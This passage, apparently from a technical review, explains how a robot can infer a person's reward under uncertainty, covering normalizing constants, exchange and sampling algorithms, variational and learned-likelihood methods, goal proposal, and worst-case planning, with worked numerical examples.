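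The extra term helps because a small sample can miss the good alternatives. Suppose the robot draws two proxies for the example and both lead along route B, which has a one in four chance of happening. The sum is then the same for all three candidates, so the posterior stays at one third each. The extra term accounts for the fact that a designer who minds neither grass nor lava could have had route A. With it, the posterior becomes 0.43, 0.43 and 0.14, compared with the exact answer of 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06. However, the robot must solve an additional planning problem for every candidate it considers.

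The other approximation replaces the alternative proxies with alternative trajectories:

$$\hat P(w \mid \tilde w) \;\propto\; \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^\top\tilde\phi)}{\left(\int \exp(w^\top\phi(\xi))\, d\xi\right)^{\beta}}\,P(w).$$

Apart from the power $\beta$, this is the posterior of maximum-entropy IRL for a single demonstration with feature counts $\tilde\phi$. Raising the likelihood to the power $\beta$ has the same effect as repeating the demonstration $\beta$ times. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore describe a robot that solves the training environment with the proxy, treats the resulting feature counts as if they came from $\beta$ human demonstrations, and runs IRL on them. The robot uses a larger $\beta$ when it assumes a better designer.

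IRL software can compute the approximation, but $\beta$ then has a slightly different meaning. A larger $\beta$ in the original model describes a designer who makes one choice more carefully, whereas in the approximation it describes someone who makes more choices with the same carelessness. The following table compares the two models on the two routes from the earlier example, with $\beta = 3$, a step weight of −1, and three equally probable grass weights.

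| Grass weight | Reward of A | Reward of B | Posterior, original model | Posterior, imaginary demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −6 | −6 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| −2 | −8 | −6 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| −5 | −14 | −6 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

A careful designer with either of the stronger weights would almost certainly write a proxy that leads to B, so the original model cannot distinguish between the two weights. The approximation favours −5 because three ordinarily careless walkers are more likely to all take route B if they dislike grass more strongly. But the designer's proxy does not support this conclusion about how strongly she dislikes grass.

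### Why the zero point of a feature should not matter

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, with either version of the constant, the posterior stays the same if a modeller adds a fixed vector $\phi_0$ to the feature counts of every trajectory in the training environment. Without the constant, the posterior would change. The shift adds the same amount, $w^\top\phi_0$, to the reward of every trajectory, so it doesn't change which one is best, and the proxy's feature counts become $\tilde\phi + \phi_0$. This multiplies the numerator of the posterior by $\exp(\beta\, w^\top\phi_0)$. It also multiplies every term of $\tilde Z(w)$, and the maximum-entropy constant, by the same factor, so the factor cancels.

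Suppose both routes in the example begin and end on grass, which adds two grass cells to each. The designer cannot avoid those cells, so they should not affect the inference, and with the constant they don't. A designer with a grass weight of −2 now compares −12 with −10 instead of −8 with −6, and still has a 0.88 chance of writing a proxy that leads to B. Without the constant, route B earns −10 under the candidates that penalise grass and −6 under the one that doesn't, so the robot would be 96 per cent sure that the designer is indifferent to grass, although she steered it around every grass cell she could. The misprinted formula also fails this test, because the shift would multiply the exponentials but only add to the bare term.

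### Ignore it, sample it or take the maximum

The same difficulty affects robots that learn from demonstrations, where the constant $Z(w)$ is an integral over trajectories instead of proxies. *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions* (Hoegerman and Losey, 2023) sorts earlier methods into those that ignore the constant, those that estimate it from samples, and those that replace it with the best trajectory's score.

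Ignoring the constant is harmless if it is the same for every candidate. When the reward is linear and the weight vector has length 1, this holds if the feature vectors of the possible trajectories are distributed the same way in every direction from zero. Hoegerman and Losey's proposition states the condition slightly differently, saying that the constant is the same for all weights if and only if the feature vectors form a sphere centred on zero. This is not quite right, because a solid ball also works if trajectories fill it evenly, and a sphere works only if trajectories are spread evenly over it. Real features rarely meet the condition. For example, a cup's tilt and its height above the table can be near zero together or large together, but neither is ever negative.

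They illustrate the consequences with a robot that learns how to carry a cup. The person shows it a single angle $s$ between 0 (horizontal) and $\pi/2$ (vertical). The robot considers two rewards, equally probable at the start:

$$R_{\text{horizontal}} = -5(s+1), \qquad R_{\text{vertical}} = -(\pi/2 - s).$$

Suppose she shows it a perfectly horizontal cup, $s = 0$. This is the best she could do under the horizontal reward, and it earns −5. Under the vertical reward it is the worst she could do, yet it earns about −1.57. A robot that looks only at these numbers concludes that she wants the cup vertical. The exact constants correct this, because they take into account that every angle scores badly under the horizontal reward. With $\beta = 1$ they are

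$$Z_{\text{horizontal}} = \int_0^{\pi/2} e^{-5(s+1)}\,ds \approx 0.00135, \qquad Z_{\text{vertical}} = \int_0^{\pi/2} e^{-(\pi/2 - s)}\,ds \approx 0.792.$$

Dividing each score by its constant gives 5.00 for horizontal and 0.26 for vertical, so the robot's belief in horizontal is 0.95. If it ignores the constants, its belief is 0.03. If it instead divides by the largest possible scores, $e^{-5}$ and 1, its belief is 0.83. The next table repeats the calculation for other values of $\beta$.

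| $\beta$ | Exact constant | Constant ignored | Maximum instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

A robot that ignores the constant therefore gets worse as it assumes a more careful teacher, while one that uses the maximum gets better. Hoegerman and Losey state as a general proposition that the error from using the maximum vanishes as $\beta$ grows. Their proof replaces the integral with a finite sum, in which the best trajectory eventually outweighs all the others. This is correct for a finite list of trajectories, but in a continuous space the trajectories close to the best one keep contributing, by an amount that depends on how steeply the reward falls off around it. In the cup example, the error vanishes at every angle except 15 degrees ($s = \pi/12$), where the exact belief in horizontal approaches 5/6 as $\beta$ grows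 but the maximum gives 1/2 at every $\beta$. Ties like this matter in practice because a demonstration is often equally good under several candidate rewards.

A sampling method draws trajectories uniformly and averages their scores. Multiplying this average by the volume of the trajectory space would give an estimate of the integral, but the volume is the same for all candidates and cancels. With enough samples the estimate converges to the right answer. A small sample may miss the best trajectory, and the integral depends more on that trajectory when the teacher is more careful. In Hoegerman and Losey's tests on the cup with ten samples, sampling was more accurate at $\beta = 0.5$, and using the maximum was more accurate at $\beta = 5$.

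Most robot arm motions drawn uniformly at random are useless, so other methods choose their samples more carefully. *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a family of methods that draw trajectories from a control policy. Mehrdad, Meduri and Righetti (2025), in *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations*, solve an optimal control problem to produce each trajectory and adjust its weight in the normalising constant. They report that a small set of trajectories is then enough. The sampled proxies in inverse reward design have a similar advantage, since every behaviour in that sample is sensible under some reward.

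### Cancelling the constant

Hoegerman and Losey's own method does not estimate the constant at all. It builds on the *exchange algorithm* of Murray and colleagues, which makes the constants cancel by bringing in made-up data. Suppose a person has demonstrated a trajectory $\xi$ and the robot's current candidate is $w$. Each step of the algorithm then goes as follows:

1. Propose a nearby candidate $w'$.
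2. Draw an imaginary trajectory $\xi'$ from the observation model, as if a person whose true reward was $w'$ had demonstrated it.
3. Compute

$$a = \frac{P(w')}{P(w)} \cdot \frac{\exp(\beta R(\xi; w'))}{\exp(\beta R(\xi; w))} \cdot \frac{\exp(\beta R(\xi'; w))}{\exp(\beta R(\xi'; w'))}.$$

4. Move to $w'$ with probability $a$, or with certainty if $a$ is above 1. Otherwise stay at $w$.

The last fraction in $a$ estimates the missing ratio $Z(w)/Z(w')$ from a single draw. The estimate is correct on average but often far off, yet Murray and colleagues prove that the chain still converges to the exact posterior. In effect, the step decides whether the two candidates should swap trajectories. Before the swap, $w$ accounts for the real trajectory and $w'$ for the imaginary one, and afterwards the roles are reversed. Both arrangements involve one probability under $w$ and one under $w'$, so $Z(w)$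 and $Z(w')$ each appear once in both and cancel.

In the cup example, take $\beta = 1$, a horizontal demonstration, and a robot that always proposes switching to the other candidate. For a move from vertical to horizontal, the formula reduces to $a = e^{6s'}$, where $s'$ is the imaginary angle. This is never less than 1, so the robot always moves. For a move from horizontal to vertical, it reduces to $a = e^{-6s'}$, with $s'$ drawn from the mostly large angles that someone who wants the cup vertical would show. At $s' = 1$ the robot moves with probability 0.0025, and averaged over all such angles the probability is 0.052. The robot therefore spends $1/(1 + 0.052)$, or 95 per cent, of its time at "horizontal", which is the exact posterior, without having computed either constant.

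The imaginary trajectory is difficult to draw because the proof requires an exact draw from the observation model. Exact sampling techniques exist for some statistical models but help little with the continuous motions of a robot arm. *Double Metropolis–Hastings*, which the statistician Faming Liang published in 2010, uses a second Metropolis–Hastings chain to make the draw. *Bayesian inference for the automultinomial model with an application to landcover data* (2026) distinguishes the outer sampler, which moves between parameter values, from the inner sampler, which produces the artificial data. In Hoegerman and Losey's version, the inner sampler starts from one of the person's demonstrations and repeatedly perturbs it. It always keeps a change that raises the reward under $w'$, and keeps one that lowers the reward with a probability that shrinks as the drop gets larger.

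Hoegerman and Losey say that their method learns the person's reward asymptotically, but this claim needs qualification. *Bayesian Indirect Inference for Models with Intractable Normalizing Functions* (2020) classes double Metropolis–Hastings as asymptotically inexact because its inner chain produces only approximate draws. Running the outer chain for longer does not remove that error. The paper also cites a comparison by Park and Haran in which double Metropolis–Hastings was the most practical available method, measured by useful samples per unit of computing time.

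Hoegerman and Losey's algorithm, as printed, makes a further approximation. If a person gives $K$ demonstrations, the exchange algorithm calls for $K$ imaginary ones, but theirs draws a single imaginary trajectory and counts it $K$ times. With three horizontal demonstrations of the cup, the exact probability of "vertical" is about 0.0001, but this shortcut would give about 0.015 even with a perfect inner sampler. Here the robot is less certain than it should be, which is safer than being too certain, although the shortcut isn't guaranteed to err in that direction in other cases.

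Hoegerman and Losey's experiments suggest that the method works well despite these approximations. They simulated a robot arm pushing a box, closing a door and pouring coffee. For each task, 100 simulated people with random reward weights gave three demonstrations each, either noisily ($\beta = 5$) or consistently ($\beta = 25$). They then measured the distance between the true weights and the robot's average estimate. Double Metropolis–Hastings had the smallest error in every task at both levels of $\beta$, and ignoring the constant had the largest. For noisy people in the pushing task, the improvement was clearest over ignoring the constant ($t(99) = 7.8$) and less clear over the maximum ($t = 3.7$) and sampling ($t = 3.0$). On the cup example, Double Metropolis–Hastings took 20 per cent longer than sampling or the maximum for the same number of iterations. The simulated people obeyed the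 observation model exactly, so these results test the computation but not whether the model describes real people.

Hoegerman and Losey also tested the method with ten people, eight of whom had interacted with robots before. For three tasks, with three sets of weights per task, each participant watched the robot perform the ideal motion and then pushed its arm to correct a different motion. The analysis compared treating the corrections as independent, so that each has its own constant, with assuming that people build on their previous correction. The second assumption requires a single constant that integrates over whole sequences of corrections, which is even harder to compute. Assuming dependence lowered the error across all the methods ($F(1,29) = 10.1$). With that assumption, double Metropolis–Hastings had lower error and lower regret than each of the three alternatives ($p < 0.001$).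 The sample was small and participants were teaching a reward that someone else had chosen, but the result shows that the choice of approximation can change the robot's behavior as well as the weights it infers.

None of these tests used written rewards. A version for inverse reward design would have to draw an imaginary proxy instead of an imaginary trajectory, and the robot would have to solve a new planning problem each time it perturbed that proxy. The constant would cancel, but the robot might have to plan thousands of times per candidate, whereas the sampling approach can plan for a fixed set of proxies and reuse the results. Double Metropolis–Hastings therefore seems better suited to demonstrations and corrections, where the robot can score a perturbed trajectory without planning.

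Planning is also a bottleneck in ordinary Bayesian IRL. When the evidence consists of single actions, the normalizing constant is a short sum over the available actions, but the robot must plan for each candidate reward to know how good those actions are. The experiments in *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) include ValueWalk, a method that searches over the long-run values of actions and then converts them into rewards, which is faster than planning for each reward.

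### Estimating the likelihood from examples

All the methods so far start from a formula for the person's choices, but *likelihood-free* methods need only a way to generate such choices. The simplest is rejection sampling in *approximate Bayesian computation* (ABC), which *Full Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via LF-IBIS* (2026) describes for agents that are learning about their environment. This method draws a candidate from the prior, simulates data from it, and keeps the candidate if the simulated data are close enough to the real data. The kept candidates are an approximate sample from the posterior.

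In the example with two routes, the robot would repeatedly pick one of the three candidates at random, simulate a designer with that true reward, and keep the candidate if her proxy led to route B. It would keep each of the two candidates that penalise grass 88 per cent of the time and the other 12 per cent of the time. The kept samples would contain the three candidates in the proportions 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06, as in the exact posterior. When the behaviour is more complex, simulations rarely match it exactly, so the method has to accept near misses, usually judged by a few summary statistics. A loose tolerance makes the posterior less precise, while a strict one rejects most of the simulations.

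*Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Summary Data* (2017) uses ABC to infer rewards when an observer has only summaries of someone's path, such as its length. Computing the exact likelihood would require adding up the probabilities of all the paths that fit the summary. The ABC version instead trains an agent on a candidate reward, simulates its paths, and measures how far their summaries are from the observed ones. It does this for a limited number of well-chosen candidates, then fits a statistical model to the discrepancies to predict how likely any other candidate is to produce a small one. On a test problem small enough for the exact method, ABC recovered the reward parameters about as well and considerably faster.

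Approximate Bayesian computation (ABC) is attractive for written rewards because it does not require a formula for the designer's behaviour. The probability that trial and error ends at a particular proxy is hard to write down, but it is easy to simulate someone who adjusts the weights until the robot behaves acceptably. However, the simulation would require planning at every adjustment, and its results would be only as good as its account of how designers work. ABC is less useful for the exponential observation model, because simulating that designer means sampling from the distribution whose normalising constant is hard to compute.

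Recent work mostly replaces the repeated simulations with a trained neural network. In *neural posterior estimation*, a network learns from many simulated pairs of parameters and data to output a posterior directly. *Pawsterior* (2026) develops this method for general scientific simulators. The variational methods in *MAVRL* and *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also fit a simpler distribution to the posterior over rewards, but they still use a likelihood.

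Another option is to learn the likelihood from real behaviour. Mandyam, Li and colleagues (2023), in *KD-BIRL*, assume that the learner has already seen experts perform several training tasks whose rewards it knows. A hospital, for example, might have records of treatments along with notes on what each clinician was trying to achieve. The learner then estimates the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$ under a candidate $w$ from the recorded examples $(s_j, a_j, w_j)$:

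$$\hat p(s, a \mid w) = \frac{\sum_j K\big(d[(s,a),(s_j,a_j)]\big)\; K'\big(d[w, w_j]\big)}{\sum_j K'\big(d[w, w_j]\big)}.$$

The *kernels* $K$ and $K'$ are functions that shrink as the distance $d$ grows. The denominator counts the examples from experts with similar rewards, and the numerator counts the ones in which the expert also did something similar in a similar state. This *kernel density estimate* requires no normalising constant over alternatives and no planning. It also doesn't require the assumption that experts are noisily rational, because the relation between reward and behaviour comes from the data.

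Mandyam and colleagues prove that the posterior eventually concentrates on rewards that produce the same behaviour as the true one. The result requires unlimited data from both the new task and the training tasks, and training rewards that cover the space of possible rewards well. Their experiments are far from these conditions, with known rewards from only two to four training tasks. The method still did well in the hardest experiment, a simulation of sepsis treatment in which a neural network compressed each patient's 46 measurements to three features. With fewer than 1,000 examples from the new task, its regret was lower than or comparable to that of a variational method called AVRIL. The comparison with plain AVRIL is somewhat unfair, since AVRIL had no access to the training tasks. A second version of AVRIL used them only through the mean and variance of their rewards.

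Applying this method to written rewards would require very many proxies written for known goals, because kernel estimates get worse quickly as the number of reward parameters grows. In a five-by-five grid with a separate reward for each cell, Mandyam and colleagues' method found the right goal but assigned wrong values to some of the other cells. They had to describe the reward by a few features before they could move on to larger problems.

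## How is a very large set of possible rewards searched?

A robot may be able to compute the likelihood of any single candidate reward but still have too many candidates to score. For example, ten weights with eleven possible settings each give about 26 billion candidates. Scoring a candidate often requires planning with it to work out what a person with that reward would do. In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024) state that exact inference takes $O(GBT)$ computation, where $G$ is the number of possible goals (each a reward for one particular outcome), $B$ is the planning effort per step and $T$ is the number of observed steps. The computation grows only linearly with $G$, but $G$ can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

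### Sampling the candidates

The simplest method is to draw $N$ candidates from the prior, multiply each one's probability by the likelihood of the evidence, and divide by the total. The robot plans once per candidate and can reuse the plans when more evidence arrives from the same environment. But this method ignores every reward outside the sample. If a reward has four weights, and a candidate is useful only when each weight falls in the right tenth of its range, then one draw in 10,000 is useful. A sample of 1,000 would have a 90 per cent chance of containing no useful candidate.

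Markov chain sampling spends its effort where the posterior is high. Ramachandran and Amir's original Bayesian IRL takes a random walk over a grid of reward values and accepts or rejects each step by the Metropolis–Hastings rule. The probability of an action $a$ in state $s$ under a candidate $w$ is

$$P(a \mid s, w) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q^*_w(s,a))}{\sum_b \exp(\beta\, Q^*_w(s,b))},$$

where $Q^*_w(s,a)$ is the most reward the person can expect after taking that action. Finding $Q^*_w$ takes a planning call for every proposed candidate, including those the walk rejects. For an Atari video game, Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, put the price of a single sample at more than ten hours of reinforcement learning on a graphics processor. At that rate, 100,000 samples would take over a century.

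The walk can also stay among one group of good candidates and never reach another, and it is hard to tell when it has run for long enough. Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the original bound on the walk's convergence time grows with the square of the number of states and does not hold when there are infinitely many.

A *particle filter* suits evidence that arrives piece by piece. It keeps $N$ weighted candidates, called particles, and multiplies each weight by the probability of the latest action under that candidate. It then *resamples* by drawing $N$ particles from the old set in proportion to their weights, so the robot stops using computation on very unlikely candidates. In a fixed environment this takes $N$ planning calls in all.

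The filter loses variety because resampling copies old candidates and never creates new ones. This matters less when tracking a moving object, whose motion spreads the copies out again, but a person's reward stays fixed. Even if all the weights are equal, drawing 100 particles from 100 with replacement leaves about 63 distinct candidates, and a second round leaves about 47. After about 200 rounds, typically only copies of a single candidate remain. Real evidence speeds up this loss, and one careless action by the person can remove the true reward early. *Rejuvenation* restores variety by perturbing the particles or adding new ones, but the robot must plan for each new candidate and check it against everything the person has done.

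### Fitting a distribution instead

*Variational inference* replaces the search with an optimisation. The modeller picks a family of simple distributions $q_\phi$ over rewards $R$ and adjusts the parameters $\phi$ to maximise

$$\mathcal F(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{q_\phi}\left[\log P(\mathcal D \mid R)\right] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(q_\phi(R)\,\|\,P(R)\right).$$

The first term is high when rewards drawn from $q_\phi$ explain the observed behaviour $\mathcal D$, and the second penalises $q_\phi$ for moving away from the prior. Maximising the difference is equivalent to minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence from $q_\phi$ to the posterior.

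In Chan and van der Schaar's method, AVRIL, a neural network outputs a mean and a variance for the reward in each state. Computing the likelihood would still require planning for every reward drawn from $q_\phi$, so AVRIL trains a second network, $Q_\theta$, to approximate the values $Q^*$ and predict the expert's actions. These values imply a reward, $Q_\theta(s,a) - \gamma\, Q_\theta(s',a')$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $s'$ and $a'$ are the next state and action. Another term in the objective keeps this reward probable under $q_\phi$. The two networks train together once on recorded behaviour, without planning. Chan and van der Schaar estimate that this is faster than Markov chain sampling by a factor roughly equal to the number of samples the chain would need.

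They also call the shortcut "theoretically suspect", because a set of values corresponds to one reward and cannot reflect a distribution of rewards. They give no bound on how far the result may be from the true posterior.

Variational inference can be overconfident even without this shortcut. Suppose the evidence leaves two equally likely candidates: the person minds grass but not mud, or mud but not grass. An approximation that treats the two dislikes as independent cannot represent "one or the other". If it gave each dislike a probability of one half, it would give "minds neither" a probability of one quarter. The evidence has ruled that out, so the divergence would be infinite. The best available fit gives all the probability to one candidate and none to the other.

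Chan and van der Schaar tested AVRIL mainly on records of intensive-care patients. The task was to predict whether doctors put a patient on a ventilator and, in a harder version, whether they also gave antibiotics. AVRIL had the highest accuracy and average precision of the methods compared in both versions. This is evidence that AVRIL imitates well, but it is little evidence about the quality of its posterior, because nobody knows the doctors' true reward. A small grid world with a known reward offers a more direct check. AVRIL's uncertainty there was greatest in the places the demonstrator had rarely or never visited, as it should be.

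Wu, Zhao and Wu (2026), in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also fit a variational distribution over rewards, but they assume the expert's reward varies from one occasion to the next, as it might for a robot handling fragile objects. A wide distribution could then reflect this variation rather than uncertainty about the reward, in which case more demonstrations would not narrow it.

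### Sampling only the last layer

Brown and colleagues' method, Bayesian REX, avoids planning by using a different kind of evidence, rankings of demonstrations. It treats each ranked pair as a noisily rational choice between the two trajectories. Both already exist, so the robot does not need to work out what the best possible trajectory would be.

The features come from a neural network. Brown and colleagues first train it on the demonstrations to reproduce the rankings and to do tasks that need no labels, such as predicting the next frame or judging how far apart in time two frames are. They then freeze everything except the last layer, whose 64 weights become $w$. The reward is again linear, now in learned features, so the robot computes each demonstration's feature counts only once. With 12 demonstrations, evaluating each new candidate takes about 12 × 64 = 768 multiplications. Markov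 chain sampling produces 100,000 candidates in about five minutes on a laptop.

Brown and colleagues tested Bayesian REX on five Atari games, hiding the score and supplying 12 mediocre demonstrations ranked by their true scores. Agents trained on the average of the sampled rewards beat the best demonstration in every game. In Breakout, they averaged 391 points, while the best demonstration scored 32. In small grid worlds, where ordinary Bayesian IRL is computationally feasible, it did significantly better than Bayesian REX when both methods had more than five optimal demonstrations and no rankings. Bayesian REX did better with ranked, suboptimal demonstrations.

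The method doesn't represent uncertainty about the features. If the first round of training discards something the true reward depends on, no setting of the last layer can recover it. The demonstrations can also be too narrow. Brown and colleagues checked for this by using the posterior to rate agents that do nothing, alongside four partly trained ones.

| Game | Agent | Predicted return (mean) | Predicted return (5th percentile) | Real score |
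|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | Best of the four | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,586.7 |
| Beam Rider | Never acts | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 |
| Breakout | Best of the four | 13.9 | 6.2 | 41.2 |
| Breakout | Never releases the ball | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 |

Idle agents survive for a very long time, and better play in the demonstrations tended to last longer, so the learned rewards probably gave a small reward for every moment of survival. In Beam Rider, the 5th percentile reveals the problem because idling scores very badly under some candidate rewards. In Breakout it doesn't, since the idle agent's 5th percentile is higher than that of the weakest trained agent, which at least scored 1.9 points. Brown and colleagues then added two more ranked runs, an idle one at the bottom and one from a strong agent at the top, and the idle agent's predicted mean fell to −5.0. The 64 features could therefore already distinguish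 idling from playing, but the original demonstrations had given the robot no evidence for using them that way.

### Proposing goals before weighing them

A grid of weights gives the robot a defined set of candidates to search. If a person might be spelling any word or building any house, the robot must first generate plausible candidates. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use a game called Block Words to study how people do this. An observer watches someone stack lettered blocks and guesses the word. A set of nine to eleven blocks can spell between about 150 and 800 English words.

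Their algorithm extends the particle filter. After each action it does the following:

1. Propose $N$ new words by completing what is on the table. A model of letter sequences might suggest "pink" once "i" stands on "nk".
2. Plan for each new word and compute how well those plans explain all the actions so far.
3. Weight the new word by its joint probability with the actions, divided by the probability of proposing it. The division stops a word from gaining weight merely because it comes to mind easily.
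4. Update the weights of the older words, resample down to $N$, and merge duplicates.

If the person now puts "t" on top of "p", a letter model would still suggest "pink", since "ink" is still there to complete. But someone spelling "pink" would be unlikely to cover the "p" she needed next, so the planning step removes "pink". The algorithm plans for only $N$ new words per step instead of hundreds. The drawback is that it can't consider a word until something on the table suggests it.

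Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested 100 participants on 16 scenarios, with 50 participants per scenario, and measured how much each model's probabilities overlapped with people's guesses. They excluded about a fifth of the responses, mostly from participants who never removed a guess. The algorithm scored 0.33 to 0.36, exact inference over every valid word scored 0.31, and proposals without planning scored 0.30 to 0.32. Guesses from two halves of the participants overlapped by 0.44, so a better model could still score higher. The version of the algorithm that matched people most closely used only two particles. Like people, it favoured "atom" and "custom" in a scenario designed to mislead.

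A robot should aim for accuracy rather than reproduce human mistakes, and the quality of the proposals affects accuracy. With two particles, an algorithm that generated proposals by completing the tower of blocks at random gave the true word an average probability of 0.115. Basing proposals on the latest move raised this to 0.153. Random proposals with fifty particles gave 0.160, so extra computation can partly make up for poor proposals. Without the planning step, the probability from random proposals stayed near 0.07 regardless of the number of samples.

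### Reward functions written by language models

A language model can propose candidate rewards as computer programs, which removes the need to choose features in advance. In *GRACE*, Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025) show a model expert trajectories and ask it to write Python functions that assign a reward to each state. They score each function by how well it separates the expert's states from other states. The model then revises the better functions, using examples of states that those functions misclassified. The researchers train an agent on the best function so far, add its trajectories to the non-expert examples, and repeat the cycle.

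On four simulated bodies that learn to move, the method needed about 2,000 calls to the language model per task, in addition to the training runs. When the model was GPT-4o, agents trained on the resulting reward scored 2,143 on the one-legged Hopper, against 2,212 for agents trained on the true reward. On the Humanoid they scored 5,809 against 6,455, and an older imitation method given 200 demonstrations reached 6,521. An engineer can read the reward programs, but Sapora and colleagues keep only the best one, so the robot has no record of which other rewards fitted the behaviour about as well.

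Some researchers weigh the programs that a language model suggests. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) has a model write programs for how an agent behaves, multiplies each program's prior by the probability it gives to the observed actions, and predicts with the most likely programs. These programs output actions directly, so scoring them takes no planning. Scoring a reward program would require a call to a planner, but the reward could also guide a robot with a different body or in a different place. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026) approximates a distribution over infinitely many programs in a similar way, and points out that differently written programs may compute the same function. Ten versions of one reward should therefore count as one candidate. Otherwise the robot will treat the number of times the language model wrote a reward as evidence about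 what the person wants.

### Learning to predict the goal

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) train a network to output beliefs about the goal directly. They test it in a version of the building game Minecraft, where an assistant that can't see the plan tries to help a person build a house. The space is 11 × 10 × 10 cells with ten types of block, which allows more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. Earlier work of this kind had fewer than 20 possible goals.

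The network takes the history of both players' actions as input and has four outputs: the assistant's next action, the value of the situation, the person's next action, and the goal. The goal output is a probability for each type of block in each cell, 11,000 numbers in all. The network learns from simulated games in which the true house $\theta$ is known, with a penalty of $-\log \hat p(\theta \mid h)$ that grows as the probability it gives $\theta$ after history $h$ falls. During training, a tree search uses these predictions to choose actions. After training, the assistant doesn't need candidates, and Laidlaw and colleagues found that it did equally well without the tree search.

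Predicting each cell separately loses information about how the cells are related. If a wall is equally likely to be all stone or all wood, the network can only assign each cell a 50 per cent chance of stone, which is also consistent with a mixed wall. This matters little in this game because the reward counts correct and incorrect blocks one at a time, so the expected reward of placing a block depends only on its own cell. It would matter more if a mixed wall were worse than one made entirely of either material.

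Separating prediction from action made a large difference. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, had to learn both from the reward alone. Most of its assistant's early guesses were wrong, so the assistant learned to build almost nothing. All three rows below use the same simulated person and unfamiliar houses.

| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share built by assistant |
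|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

Sixteen people then built a house alone and with each of three assistants. They rated the assistants' helpfulness out of 5, giving 3.1 to AssistanceZero, 1.7 to an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and 4.0 to an expert human. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. When someone broke a block or two of a wall that was too high, AssistanceZero often removed the other excess blocks.

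The network's predictions about the goal depend on the games it trained on. Laidlaw and colleagues found that these predictions overfitted to the houses it had seen most recently, so they added a penalty for drifting from its earlier predictions. Without the penalty, the assistant's share of the building fell from 25 to 18 per cent, although the margins of error overlap. Assistants did worst when they had trained with simulated people who pursued the reward by reinforcement learning alone, and better when the simulation also imitated recordings of five real players. The test houses were new, but they came from the same collection as the training houses. Helping someone build something other than a house, such as a ship, would be much harder.

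### When nobody proposed the true reward

All these methods can assign a high probability to the wrong reward if the right one is not among the candidates. Suppose an observer of Block Words has come up with only "pink" and "sink", and the person is spelling something else. Each action has probability 0.02 under "pink" and 0.01 under "sink". After five actions, "pink" is 32 times as probable as "sink", so the observer is 97 per cent sure of it, although both words explain the actions very badly.

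Low likelihoods before normalisation are a sign that the correct word may be missing from the candidates. One way to use this sign is to add a "something else" candidate, under which the person picks uniformly among, for example, ten possible actions. If all three candidates began with equal probability, this one would have more than 99.9 per cent after the same five actions. The observer still wouldn't know the word, but would know to propose more. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' algorithm proposes new words after every action anyway, and it checks each one against the whole history, so a word proposed late can still become more probable than one that led early on.

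Poor fit can't reveal a missing reward that differs from the others only in situations the robot has not seen. For example, a language model might use general knowledge to propose a program that penalises lava, but if the park has no lava, that program would score the same on trajectories from the park as an otherwise identical one without the penalty. A method that returns a single program would have to choose between them arbitrarily, whereas a robot that kept both would still recognise its uncertainty when it reached lava.

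## How should a robot act while it is unsure of its reward?

A robot with a posterior over rewards could simply pick the trajectory with the highest expected reward. For a linear reward, this gives

$$\arg\max_{\xi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[w^\top\phi(\xi)\right] \;=\; \arg\max_{\xi}\; \bar w^\top\phi(\xi),$$

where $\bar w$ is the average of the weights under the posterior. The robot therefore acts exactly as if it were certain that the true weights were $\bar w$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues object that this wastes the effort of computing the uncertainty, and their robot plans for the worst case instead.

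### The average and the worst case

In the earlier example with three candidate rewards, the robot ended up with probability 0.47 that lava carries a penalty of 3 per cell and 0.53 that it is harmless. Suppose the robot is then tested in an environment with a 4-step route over one lava cell and a 6-step detour around it.

| Route | Reward if lava is harmless | Reward if lava is −3 | Average | Worst case |
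|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over the lava | −4 | −7 | −5.4 | −7 |
| Detour | −6 | −6 | −6 | −6 |

A robot that maximises expected reward crosses the lava, because the average lava weight of −1.4 is a smaller loss than two extra steps. It would take the detour if it planned for the worst case instead.

Crossing isn't obviously a mistake. If the posterior is right, the robot gains 2 with probability 0.53 and loses 1 with probability 0.47. If the harmful candidate had a lava weight of −30, the average for crossing would fall to about −18 and both robots would detour. The better argument for caution is that the average lava weight comes entirely from the prior, so these numbers deserve little trust. With a prior symmetric around zero, the average lava weight would be zero and the robot would treat lava as ordinary ground.

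### Two ways to take the worst case

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues draw a set $W$ of weight vectors from the posterior. The robot can then look for the trajectory whose total reward is highest under the least favourable sample:

$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi}\; \min_{w \in W}\; w^\top\phi(\xi).$$

Alternatively, it can take the minimum separately at each time step, where $s_t$ is the state at time $t$:

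$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi}\; \sum_{t}\, \min_{w \in W}\; w^\top\phi(s_t).$$

The per-step version is more conservative because a different sample can supply the minimum at each step. It is also easier to compute because it assigns one fixed number to each state, so an ordinary planner can use it. The per-trajectory version needs a special method such as linear programming.

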